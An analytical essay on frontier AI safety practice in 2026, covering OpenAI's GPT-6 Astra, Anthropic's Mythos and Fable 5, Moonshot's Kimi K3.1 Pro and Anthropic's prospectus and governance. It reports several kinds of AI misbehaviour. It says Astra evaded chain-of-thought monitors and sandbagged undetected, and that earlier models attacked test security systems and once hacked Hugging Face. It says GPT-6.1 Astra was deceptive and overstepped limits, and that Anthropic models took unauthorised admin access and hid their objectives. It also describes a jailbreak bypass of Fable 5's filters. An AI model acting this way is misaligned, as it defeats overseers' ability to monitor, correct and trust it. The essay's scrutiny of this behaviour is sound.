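OpenAI says the new security work "has incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" but doesn't say how much it cost. Its most specific figure is for monitoring, which it estimates takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use being monitored. Automated checks now run whenever Astra uses tools, and page staff if they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Staff are expected to stop the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

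Some of the burden continued after the release. OpenAI extended the monitoring to customers whose work involves tools, initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and warned other customers that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

OpenAI accepted these drawbacks while its rival Anthropic carried on. In mid-August, Anthropic said its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's framework would have let it lower its safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. It would have had to announce the change, show that its safeguards were still better than the competitor's, and judge that the overall risk would not meaningfully rise. In its announcements, OpenAI justified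 releasing Astra by citing its safeguards and did not rely on this clause.

SB 53's fines are too small to have been much of a motive. Fear of a second escape, by a model better at hacking, probably mattered more. OpenAI had its own systems and reputation to protect, which makes Astra an easier case than the one Anthropic worried about, in which a careful company pauses for the public's benefit and gains nothing itself.

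### Did OpenAI follow the rule?

The framework requires a "halt", but OpenAI only slowed down. OpenAI could argue that it never had to halt. In early August it only suspected that Astra was Critical, and the framework asks for extra safeguards, not a halt, when a model is forecast to reach that level. By the time OpenAI confirmed the rating, it had written stricter requirements and applied them. The rule also doesn't require the standard to be public. On the wording alone, this defence is better than the one OpenAI made for Codex.

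In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the document in August 2026, and when OpenAI confirmed Astra's rating on September 1, *Path to Astra* linked to the 2025 version. OpenAI hadn't promised to finish the update first, but it was deciding how safe a Critical model had to be while it had one waiting for release, which is a bad time for any company to set a standard.

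OpenAI broke the rule if it already believed Astra was Critical and kept developing it before the Critical standard existed. Two documents would show whether OpenAI complied: the standard it was using, with its approval date, and a log of the Astra work done between August 7 and that date.

### The grounds for release

Most of the published evidence compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5% of requests written to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, while Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also built a test from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the evaluation its models were taking when they hacked Hugging Face. It left the surrounding security systems open to attack to see whether the models would attack them instead of doing the task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. In a simulation of more than 54,000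 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

These are large improvements, but the framework doesn't ask whether a model is better than the last one. It asks whether the remaining risk of severe harm is small enough. Sol was a High model and Astra is a Critical one, so a rarer failure could do far more damage. If Astra misbehaved half as often and each failure were ten times as harmful, the expected harm would be five times as great. (Those numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published real ones.)

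The zero in the ExploitGym test also may not show how the model would behave elsewhere, because a model that recognises a trap will avoid it. On September 9, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the caveats in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The card now says that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings" and that readers should weigh the results alongside signs that the model recognises when it is being tested.

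The most worrying finding is that Astra can evade the monitoring OpenAI relies on to catch whatever training misses. The monitors read the model's chain of thought, or written reasoning. Astra has more control over that text than Sol and is less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so undetected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI points out that these results come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

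That is a fair reply about how likely Astra is to misbehave, but it doesn't address how likely OpenAI is to notice. Under the framework, if a High or Critical model is found to be able to undermine its safeguards, OpenAI may require the case for those safeguards to hold up despite that ability. Any assessment of whether the case for Astra's safeguards did so would be in the company's internal safeguards report. OpenAI deserves credit for including the finding in its own launch summary, since SB 53 would probably have allowed a vaguer disclosure.

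The framework, along with the hack, led OpenAI to spend money, restrict its own researchers and delay some training by weeks. Astra's release doesn't show that the framework could have stopped a launch the company's leaders wanted, because they had the final say on whether the safeguards were sufficient.

### The model OpenAI didn't release

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it had done badly on alignment tests (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). It was more prone than earlier models to deceive and to overstep its limits in pursuit of a task.

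This is better evidence of restraint than anything that happened in August, since OpenAI gave up a planned product and told the public why. It is less clear what "the bar" was. If OpenAI fixed a score before testing, it has a rule that can stop a release. But if its leaders simply judged the results to be unsatisfactory, they made a good decision that other leaders, or the same ones when business is worse, might not repeat. Jackson gives OpenAI "a fair bit of credit" but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to decide.

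The Critical label has become fairly ordinary. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a help page for software developers, lists another model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical and says that automated checks may temporarily limit a customer's access.

### Who could settle these arguments

In all these cases, the company wrote the rule, tested the model and interpreted the result. Gallagher complains that no independent body can resolve such a dispute before a model goes on sale. OpenAI has since taken a small step towards one. On November 16 it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements include procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. An assessor with such access in February might have been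 able to ask for the Safety Advisory Group's papers on Codex.

OpenAI's practice has also moved towards what its critics wanted. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published two days later, presents alignment tests and close monitoring as part of how the company deploys models internally. The argument over Codex might never have arisen under that approach.

But assessors can only compare a company's conduct with its rules, and Gallagher thinks the rules are too weak. She points to financial reporting, where an independent board of experts writes the standards, a federal regulator oversees the board, and auditors check whether companies follow the standards. She also reports the main objection, made by the policy writer Dean Ball, that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Astra gives some support to that objection, because OpenAI first published its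 framework in December 2023 and was still defining the security requirements for a model like Astra in the summer of 2026.

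## Claude Mythos: a model held back for safety, and the charge of marketing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking skills, but declined to sell it to the public. This was five months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated "Critical" for hacking. Critics called Anthropic's decision marketing. It could have been both a sincere precaution and good marketing, so evidence that the danger was real doesn't settle the argument by itself.

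### Who got Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, together with a programme for using it to find and fix security flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven partners had access to the model, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain such software.

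Participants together received up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) they sent to the model and $125 per million it generated. Anthropic expected them to share what they learned where they could, and also gave $4 million to open-source security groups. By early June the programme had grown to roughly 200 partners in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

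Anthropic said that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of security flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company expected other developers to build models with similar skills soon, and wanted defenders to fix the flaws first. It also said it needed better safeguards before it could release such a model to everyone, and planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model.

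### Fable 5 and the government's order

Nine weeks later, on June 9, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, "a Mythos-class model that we've made safe for general use". When its classifiers detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to train a rival model on its answers, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, replies instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days to look for attacks.

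Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to it or to Mythos 5, a less restricted version for Glasswing's partners. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg News report that News Times (2026) republished. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

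Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that before this order, the department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology and had long held that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued. Members of Congress asked for the factual basis of the order in a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published.

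The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner that also sells Anthropic's models. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the flaws the company had seen minor and said that other public models could find them too. It argued that recalling products over bypasses this narrow would stop every developer from releasing new models. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

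On June 26 Lutnick let a group of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, citing "significant progress" in talks, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on June 30. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future models and report malicious activity. DW reports that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. In a post on X reported by Fortune (2026), he wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, though AI researchers usually use that word to mean something else.

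Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but interrupted harmless coding work more often. The two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes scoring each bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it leaves for the attacker, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's bypass would score low on added ability, because Anthropic found that several weaker models could spot the same flaws and that even Haiku 4.5, a small model, could write the same demonstration.

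### The argument that danger sells

Brian Phillips made the charge in *The Ringer* on May 6, in passages that Naureckas (2026), of the media watchdog FAIR, quotes at length. Phillips notes that Ford's chief executive doesn't give speeches about how much deadlier a new pickup truck will make the roads. AI companies talk about the dangers of their products, he argues, because they are also selling a story about power. In his view, people might put up a trillion dollars for "something so powerful that it has the potential to destroy humanity", but not for a handy tool that still has some flaws.

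Phillips adds that the story leads customers to excuse bad products. A search engine that tells people to put glue on pizza would normally count as a failed launch, but customers who believe they are living through a revolution will forgive it. In a longer extract on ayjay's blog (2026), he extends the argument to investors, who can bet on a company that might end the world because their losses won't matter if it does.

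This argument is hard to rebut because it doesn't require Anthropic to be lying, but the comparison with Ford is flawed. Nobody buys a truck because it is deadly, whereas a security company wants Mythos for the same skill that makes it dangerous. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) advertises the model's ability to find vulnerabilities and show that they are exploitable. An honest warning about Mythos was therefore bound to sound like a sales pitch, whatever Anthropic's motives.

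Sam Altman of OpenAI called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", though he conceded that some of the safety concerns were legitimate. He compared it to building a bomb and then selling people a shelter for $100 million, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Anthropic's announcement mentioned $100 million only as the value of the free use it was giving away. OpenAI had faced the same charge three years earlier, when the *Los Angeles Times* columnist Brian Merchant wrote "Afraid of AI? The startups selling it want you to be". Hendrix (2023), in *Is OpenAI Cultivating Fear to Sell AI?*, interviewed Merchant about it.

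Quanta Magazine (2026) applied the argument to system cards. It pointed out that companies publish these documents voluntarily, and suggested that they make their products sound frightening because it is "the best advertising money can't buy". Its example was OpenAI's card for GPT-4, which included an alarming story about the model but left out how much humans had prompted it. The complaint about GPT-4's card is fair, but by the time the article appeared, California's SB 53 had made some of this disclosure compulsory.

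Another version of the charge, published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, is that talk of danger helps keep regulators away, but in June it seems to have drawn them in. Mayer Brown thought the government's fear about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis in public information about the models' offensive abilities, and much of that information came from Anthropic's own announcements.

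### GPT-2, the earlier example

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. It released only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, was an author of the GPT-2 paper. During the Mythos debate, Low (2026) reposted an article that cites a *Slate* headline from the time, which said OpenAI had called the model "too dangerous to release".

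OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then the restriction had little effect, because two computer scientists from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own copy in August, using an estimated $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The following year OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3 private and sold access to the model, partly to limit misuse and partly to make money.

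The GPT-2 case shows that a developer can overestimate a danger or warn of it years too early. It is less useful for judging Mythos, because OpenAI was predicting what people might do with machine-written text, while Anthropic could point to specific flaws in existing programs.

### What outsiders could check

Some of the flaws described in Anthropic's announcement are the best evidence against the idea that it made the danger up. They were in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux, three widely used pieces of software that Anthropic doesn't control, and the one in OpenBSD was 27 years old. The maintainers had already fixed all of them, which they would have had no reason to do if the flaws weren't real.

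For many flaws that had not yet been fixed, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a document. Almost any change to the document produces a different code. When Anthropic later releases the details of a flaw, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the company had written them down by April. This gives Anthropic a reason not to bluff, though the figure of "thousands" remains its own count until it publishes the rest of the details.

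Two test results for Mythos Preview don't depend on Anthropic's own description of the model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, said in a December report on OpenAI's models that Mythos Preview had in April become the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. Mythos was also the biggest single leap in three years on Epoch's index of 40 evaluations, according to a podcast description on pods.ee.

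On the day of the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that he accepted the restriction. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* noted that the model's hacking skills came from general improvements rather than special training. If so, Anthropic's competitors would reach the same level by improving their own models.

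OpenAI soon did something that looked similar. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. By December GPT-6 Astra could break into the hardest of the UK institute's simulated company networks in every completed run, although the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the model extra access. Anthropic was therefore right to predict that such skills would spread, so holding Mythos back could give defenders a head start of only some months.

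The evidence on Fable 5's safeguards is more mixed. Outside testers who were offered rewards found no universal jailbreak (a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities) in more than 1,000 hours of testing. But Anthropic disclosed at launch that the UK institute had made progress towards one in a brief first attempt, which a company interested only in publicity could have left out.

Anthropic's statements are less helpful, because its interests changed between April and June. In April it gained by making the model sound powerful, but by June its product had been switched off and it gained by showing that the reported bypass was trivial. Both accounts can be true, since Fable's filters are supposed to block what Mythos can do, but the second needed outside support. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily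 strong.

### What Anthropic gave up

If holding back Mythos Preview was purely a publicity stunt, it shouldn't have cost Anthropic much. Nobody outside the company can say how much it would have earned by selling the model to everyone from April to June, but there are reasons to think the lost revenue was smaller than it looks.

The $100 million in credits is valued at Anthropic's own prices. In June, Anthropic charged $10 and $50 per million tokens for Mythos 5, which it called comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. The same amount of use would have cost $40 million at those prices, and Anthropic presumably spent less than that to provide it. A shortage of computing power may also have limited the release. When Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic planned to remove it from its subscription plans after two weeks and restore it when capacity allowed. If capacity was also short in April,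 Anthropic couldn't have served everyone who wanted Mythos anyway.

The publicity was also valuable to Anthropic. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, points out that the company's valuation jumped after the April announcement, and that two months later the model was no longer too dangerous to release. The second point is a little unfair, because Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release models like Mythos once it had the right safeguards. But the timing did suit the business, since Fable 5 came out just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares (Goldman, 2026).

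Anthropic's clearest losses came after the public release. Fable 5 was unavailable for more than two weeks, customers complained that the filters blocked harmless requests, and Anthropic says the 30-day retention rule "carries real costs for us with customers". Anthropic chose the filters and the retention rule, though not the shutdown. Neither choice makes the model more attractive, so both are better evidence of sincerity than the April announcement, which may have helped the company more than it hurt.

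In an August statement that Willison (2026) quoted, Amodei doubted that warnings from AI leaders were the main reason the public dislikes AI, and blamed a much older distrust of companies and governments. He thought a "glitzy marketing campaign" with a positive spin wouldn't win people back. This answers people who think his warnings harm the industry. Phillips had made a different point, that people can dislike a company and still believe its product is hugely important.

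### One model, several products

In June, Anthropic released the same model as two products, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which differed in which safety filters it had switched on.

| Version | Who could use it | Requests about hacking | Requests about biology and chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Anyone | Passed to Opus 4.8 | Mostly passed to Opus 4.8 |
| Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners | Answered | Mostly passed to Opus 4.8 |
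| Biology access (planned in June) | Selected researchers | Passed to Opus 4.8 | Answered |

In October Anthropic opened a larger programme, with three levels of access, that security professionals can apply to join. The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out in November and work the same way. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

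This arrangement has a safety advantage over a single product. A hospital's security team can use the model's full abilities to find holes in its own systems, while a criminal who asks Fable to find such holes gets Opus 4.8's answer instead. Anthropic also knows which organisations have the unfiltered version. But the filters leave the dangerous skills in the model, so a universal jailbreak would give any Fable customer much of what Anthropic reserves for approved ones.

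The filters allowed Anthropic to sell the model to anyone, rather than only to organisations it had vetted. It could also truthfully tell most customers that they were missing nothing, since Fable performed about as well as Mythos in the 95% of sessions where no filter was triggered. Being the public version of a famous model that was once off limits also helps Fable's sales.

Anthropic charged the same for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so it wasn't charging extra to remove its own safeguards. But access was still valuable. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security services, had Mythos Preview from the first day, while smaller competitors outside the programme did not. Altman's complaint that Anthropic picks its customers is therefore partly fair, even if the price he cited was wrong. An outside body could decide who qualifies for access, and Anthropic suggested in April that an independent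 organisation might eventually run work of this kind.

Some of the filters protect Anthropic as well as the public. The filter against distillation (training a model on another model's answers) is meant to stop dangerous abilities from reaching developers with weaker safeguards, but it also stops competitors from copying Anthropic's product cheaply. At launch, Fable 5 also had a limit on AI research, which Anthropic applied covertly. Goldman reports that Anthropic reversed this policy the next day. Customers who build AI models are often Anthropic's competitors, so a hidden limit on their work was bound to look self-serving, whatever its purpose. When customers are told about a filter, they can at least complain or buy from someone else.

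### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the price of forgetting

The Chinese company Moonshot used a different method for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. It removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

This method suits a downloadable model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic can run filters on its own servers and watch for attacks, but Moonshot loses control of each copy as soon as someone downloads it. A jailbreak can't extract knowledge that the model never learned, though a determined user could still add some of it by training the model further on the missing material.

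Moonshot deserves credit for giving a number, but a lower score on a hacking test doesn't by itself show a sacrifice, because the measure was meant to lower it. Moonshot would be sacrificing something if the model also lost abilities that customers wanted, such as ordinary programming or defensive security work, and the hacking score doesn't separate that loss from the intended one. If general coding scores had stayed the same, Moonshot would have given up very little.

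The benefit was also modest. The previous Kimi model scored 33% on the same test, so the unfiltered version would have gained 57.5 points and the released one gained 48. Moonshot removed about a sixth of the increase in hacking ability, and an attacker would still choose the new model over the old one.

Outsiders can check the 81% by downloading the model and running the test. They would need the unreleased version to check the 90.5%, the figure that makes the reduction look large. Buyers can also infer from the 90.5% how capable Moonshot's model could have been, so even an announcement about removing a dangerous skill can advertise the model. Moonshot could support its case by letting an outside tester run both versions on hacking and ordinary programming tasks, then try to train the removed skills back in.

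## Anthropic's prospectus: safety explained to investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26, before selling shares to the public for the first time. It is unusual evidence of what the company believes, because investors can sue a company that exaggerates its safety work in a prospectus, while the same exaggeration in a blog post risks some embarrassment.

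Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in such an offering can sue if the prospectus contained a materially false statement or left out something important. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The State of AI contrasts this liability with Anthropic's earlier warnings about extinction, which did the company little harm and helped it stand out from competitors. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the regulator that receives these filings, doesn't vouch for their accuracy, so companies are careful mainly because they fear lawsuits.

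The same fear leads lawyers to list every risk they can think of, since an investor who was warned can hardly claim surprise. A sentence about what "could" happen is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic expects it. Statements about what has already happened are much better evidence. A company can get into trouble for presenting a past event as only a possibility, and in 2021 a US appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, on that ground.

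On November 2, Anthropic amended its prospectus to say that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for automated AI research, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Eight days later, it told investors that it had met the threshold.

By November 17, Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Demand was strong enough for it to raise both the number of shares and the price. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), the base offering was 980 million shares at $83, or about $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record.

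### What safety earns and what it costs

Anthropic tells investors that its "safety-focused positioning" may attract businesses, and that a safety lapse could therefore hurt its revenue disproportionately. This is plausible, because a bank that chose Anthropic for seeming careful would have less reason to stay after a serious failure than one that chose it on price.

Anthropic describes safety differently when it isn't addressing investors. On the web page for the *Public Benefit Report* (2026), Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, writes that building AI safely "isn't a niche concern or a competitive differentiator". She may mean that safety shouldn't be a differentiator, which is consistent with telling investors that it is one. But someone who read only that page would not learn that Anthropic expects to make money from its reputation for safety.

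Investors have so far shown little sign of punishing weaker promises. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that SaferAI cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later, while the company's valuation rose by hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, the month it dropped its promise to pause. Its revenue was growing very quickly throughout, which probably explains most of the rise in valuation. A lower score is also much less serious than the lapses Anthropic warns about, such as a customer using its model in a deadly attack.

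Anthropic also tells investors that it could fall behind its rivals if it delays a release or limits who can use a model for safety reasons. Recently released model versions brought in more than 80% of its $16.96 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026. That is at least $13.6 billion, or about $147 million a day. California's maximum fine for a violation of SB 53, $1 million, equals about ten minutes of that revenue.

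Anthropic wouldn't lose the whole 80% in a delay, because most customers would keep using the version they had. The figure shows how quickly customers move to new models, and so how quickly they might move to a rival's. Anthropic would also still have to pay its bills during a delay. Rijo reports that the company has committed about $895 billion to future purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and it made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter even without a long delay.

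In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reaches a more worrying conclusion, that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't. He also concludes that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators without waiting for other companies, but will adopt the rest of Dario Amodei's proposals for slowing down only if the whole industry does. If he is right, Anthropic has told investors that its business depends on the kind of research for which a pause would matter most.

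### Extinction as a risk factor

Most public knowledge of the risk section comes from journalists' quotations. They most often quote its statement that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges this concern exists even "within our organization". She also quotes a warning that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

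Some of the less dramatic passages are more informative. Anthropic tells investors that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and do more and more of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could therefore undermine the work meant to make its successors safe. Anthropic adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by hiding their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure their alignment as a result. The company's researchers probably helped identify this last risk, since it is too specific for a lawyer to be likely to think of it alone.

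Anthropic also discloses that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that one model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight.

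Nolan compares this with Dario Amodei's public statements, which put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The word "could" is accurate whether the risk is one in four or one in a million. An investor who knew only the prospectus's phrase could not tell that the chief executive thought the danger was so large.

Mowshowitz goes further, arguing that Anthropic plays down the danger "quite a lot". He writes that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats misaligned models mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks the company wants credit for a great mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible, and that it understates how much it would give up for safety.

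The criticism is fair for the sentences on extinction, which attribute the danger to "AI" or "advanced AI systems" without mentioning the companies that build them. It is less fair for the passages on code and research, which are about Anthropic's own models. Anthropic had a motive to understate its willingness to sacrifice profits, because some buyers would have paid less for the shares had they known of it. But it also had a motive to be frank, because shareholders warned that safety might delay releases would find it harder to sue over a delay.

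Mills defends the filing as "unusually candid". The main argument for that view is that no comparable company had told investors its product might threaten humanity, or described its own models breaking into strangers' computers. Anthropic even warns that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". The risk section is also longer than others, at 69,800 words compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus and 50,400 in that of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, but length alone proves little because lawyers can easily add words.

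In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) raises a different objection, that a prospectus covers AI's risks to the company's shareholders but leaves out its risks to everyone else. He finds that the filing mentions people's overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions the loss of human skills. He wants the company to also publish a "Public Risk Statement" on harm to the public.

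His examples include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and a Polish doctor who lost skills by relying on an algorithm. Neither case involved Anthropic's products, so it is hard to fault the company for leaving them out. His general point is still strong, and it applies most of all to catastrophes. Someone who bought a share at $83 can't lose more than $83 on it. The shareholder's financial loss is therefore no greater if the world ends than if the company goes bankrupt, so a document written for shareholders will give the two risks about equal space.

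Anthropic warns that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. If the damage exceeded both the insurance and the company's own assets, the victims would bear the remaining cost.

Delaware law already requires something like Chakravorti's second document. A public benefit corporation must report at least every two years on how it has served its stated purpose and the people it affects. Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's disclosures describe effort rather than results. In Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei does give some results, such as more than 33,000 serious software flaws that security staff found with Claude. But that number measures how much good Anthropic's models have done, which doesn't help a reader judge how likely the models are to cause a disaster.

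### Who chooses the directors

Anthropic's answer to people who fear that shareholders will push safety aside is its governance, which has several layers.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty is stronger than the motto in Google's 2004 prospectus, "Don't Be Evil", which was not binding, as Ortutay (2026) notes in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*.

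The duty is still loose. Delaware courts accept directors' balancing if the directors were informed, had no personal stake in the decision, and reached a conclusion that at least some sensible people would approve. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, and at a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Someone harmed by an Anthropic model could sue over the injury, but not over the directors' failure to weigh it.

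**The Long-Term Benefit Trust** has up to five trustees, who own no Anthropic shares except a single special one, called Class T, which pays them nothing. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat is empty. The trustees choose their own successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a forum post from shortly before the filing. None of the four made a career in AI safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

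On the cover of the prospectus, Anthropic writes that the Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" a majority of the directors. The word "generally" matters because the Trust cannot choose a majority by itself. According to Ortutay, the Trust fills three of the board's seven seats, and the other shareholders elect another three. The Trust nominates the seventh director, but it can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

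Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic qualifies through the Trust's power over the board, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* The exemption helps the founders limit that power.

The seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds one Class F share. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors the Trust has no part in choosing. Selling more shares to the public can't dilute these votes. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* described them as new and meant to protect the founders from outside shareholders. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the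 public's, so ordinary investors would decide the outcome. The share disappears if fewer than three founders remain in the arrangement for 90 days.

Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. Each has pledged to give away 80%, which would leave about $4 billion. Even if they keep their pledges, the founders therefore have a large financial interest in Anthropic's revenue, while the trustees have none.

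The public can buy only Class A shares, which have one vote each. Together these shares carry 49.9% of the vote, and Anthropic tells buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google mostly hold Class N shares, which normally have no vote. Employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which have no financial value and can be voted only on limited matters.

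Those employee votes seem to matter most in a dispute with the Trust. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule it, which gives staff a check on the founders, who would need their support. Before the share sale, AI Lab Watch had complained that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust, and Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate it. According to loops, the agreement that governs the Trust was still unpublished in October, so outsiders could not check its exact terms.

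If the founders leave and the Class F share is gone, Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic. The board would also divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would slow a takeover by an outside buyer.

### Deciding on a three-month delay

Suppose Anthropic has finished a new model, and its safety staff want three more months to test it. If waiting lost the company a fifth (an invented figure) of what its recent models earned in the third quarter, that would be about $2.7 billion. If its costs stayed the same, a quarterly operating loss like the last one would grow from $0.6 billion to about $3.3 billion.

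| | Could order the delay | Could cancel the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, as chief executive | Yes, unless the board objected | Yes, unless the board objected |
| Any four of the seven directors | Yes | Yes |
| The Trust | No, but it could replace three directors | No, but it could replace three directors |
| The founders as shareholders | No, but they could replace three directors | No, but they could replace three directors |
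| Public shareholders | No | No |

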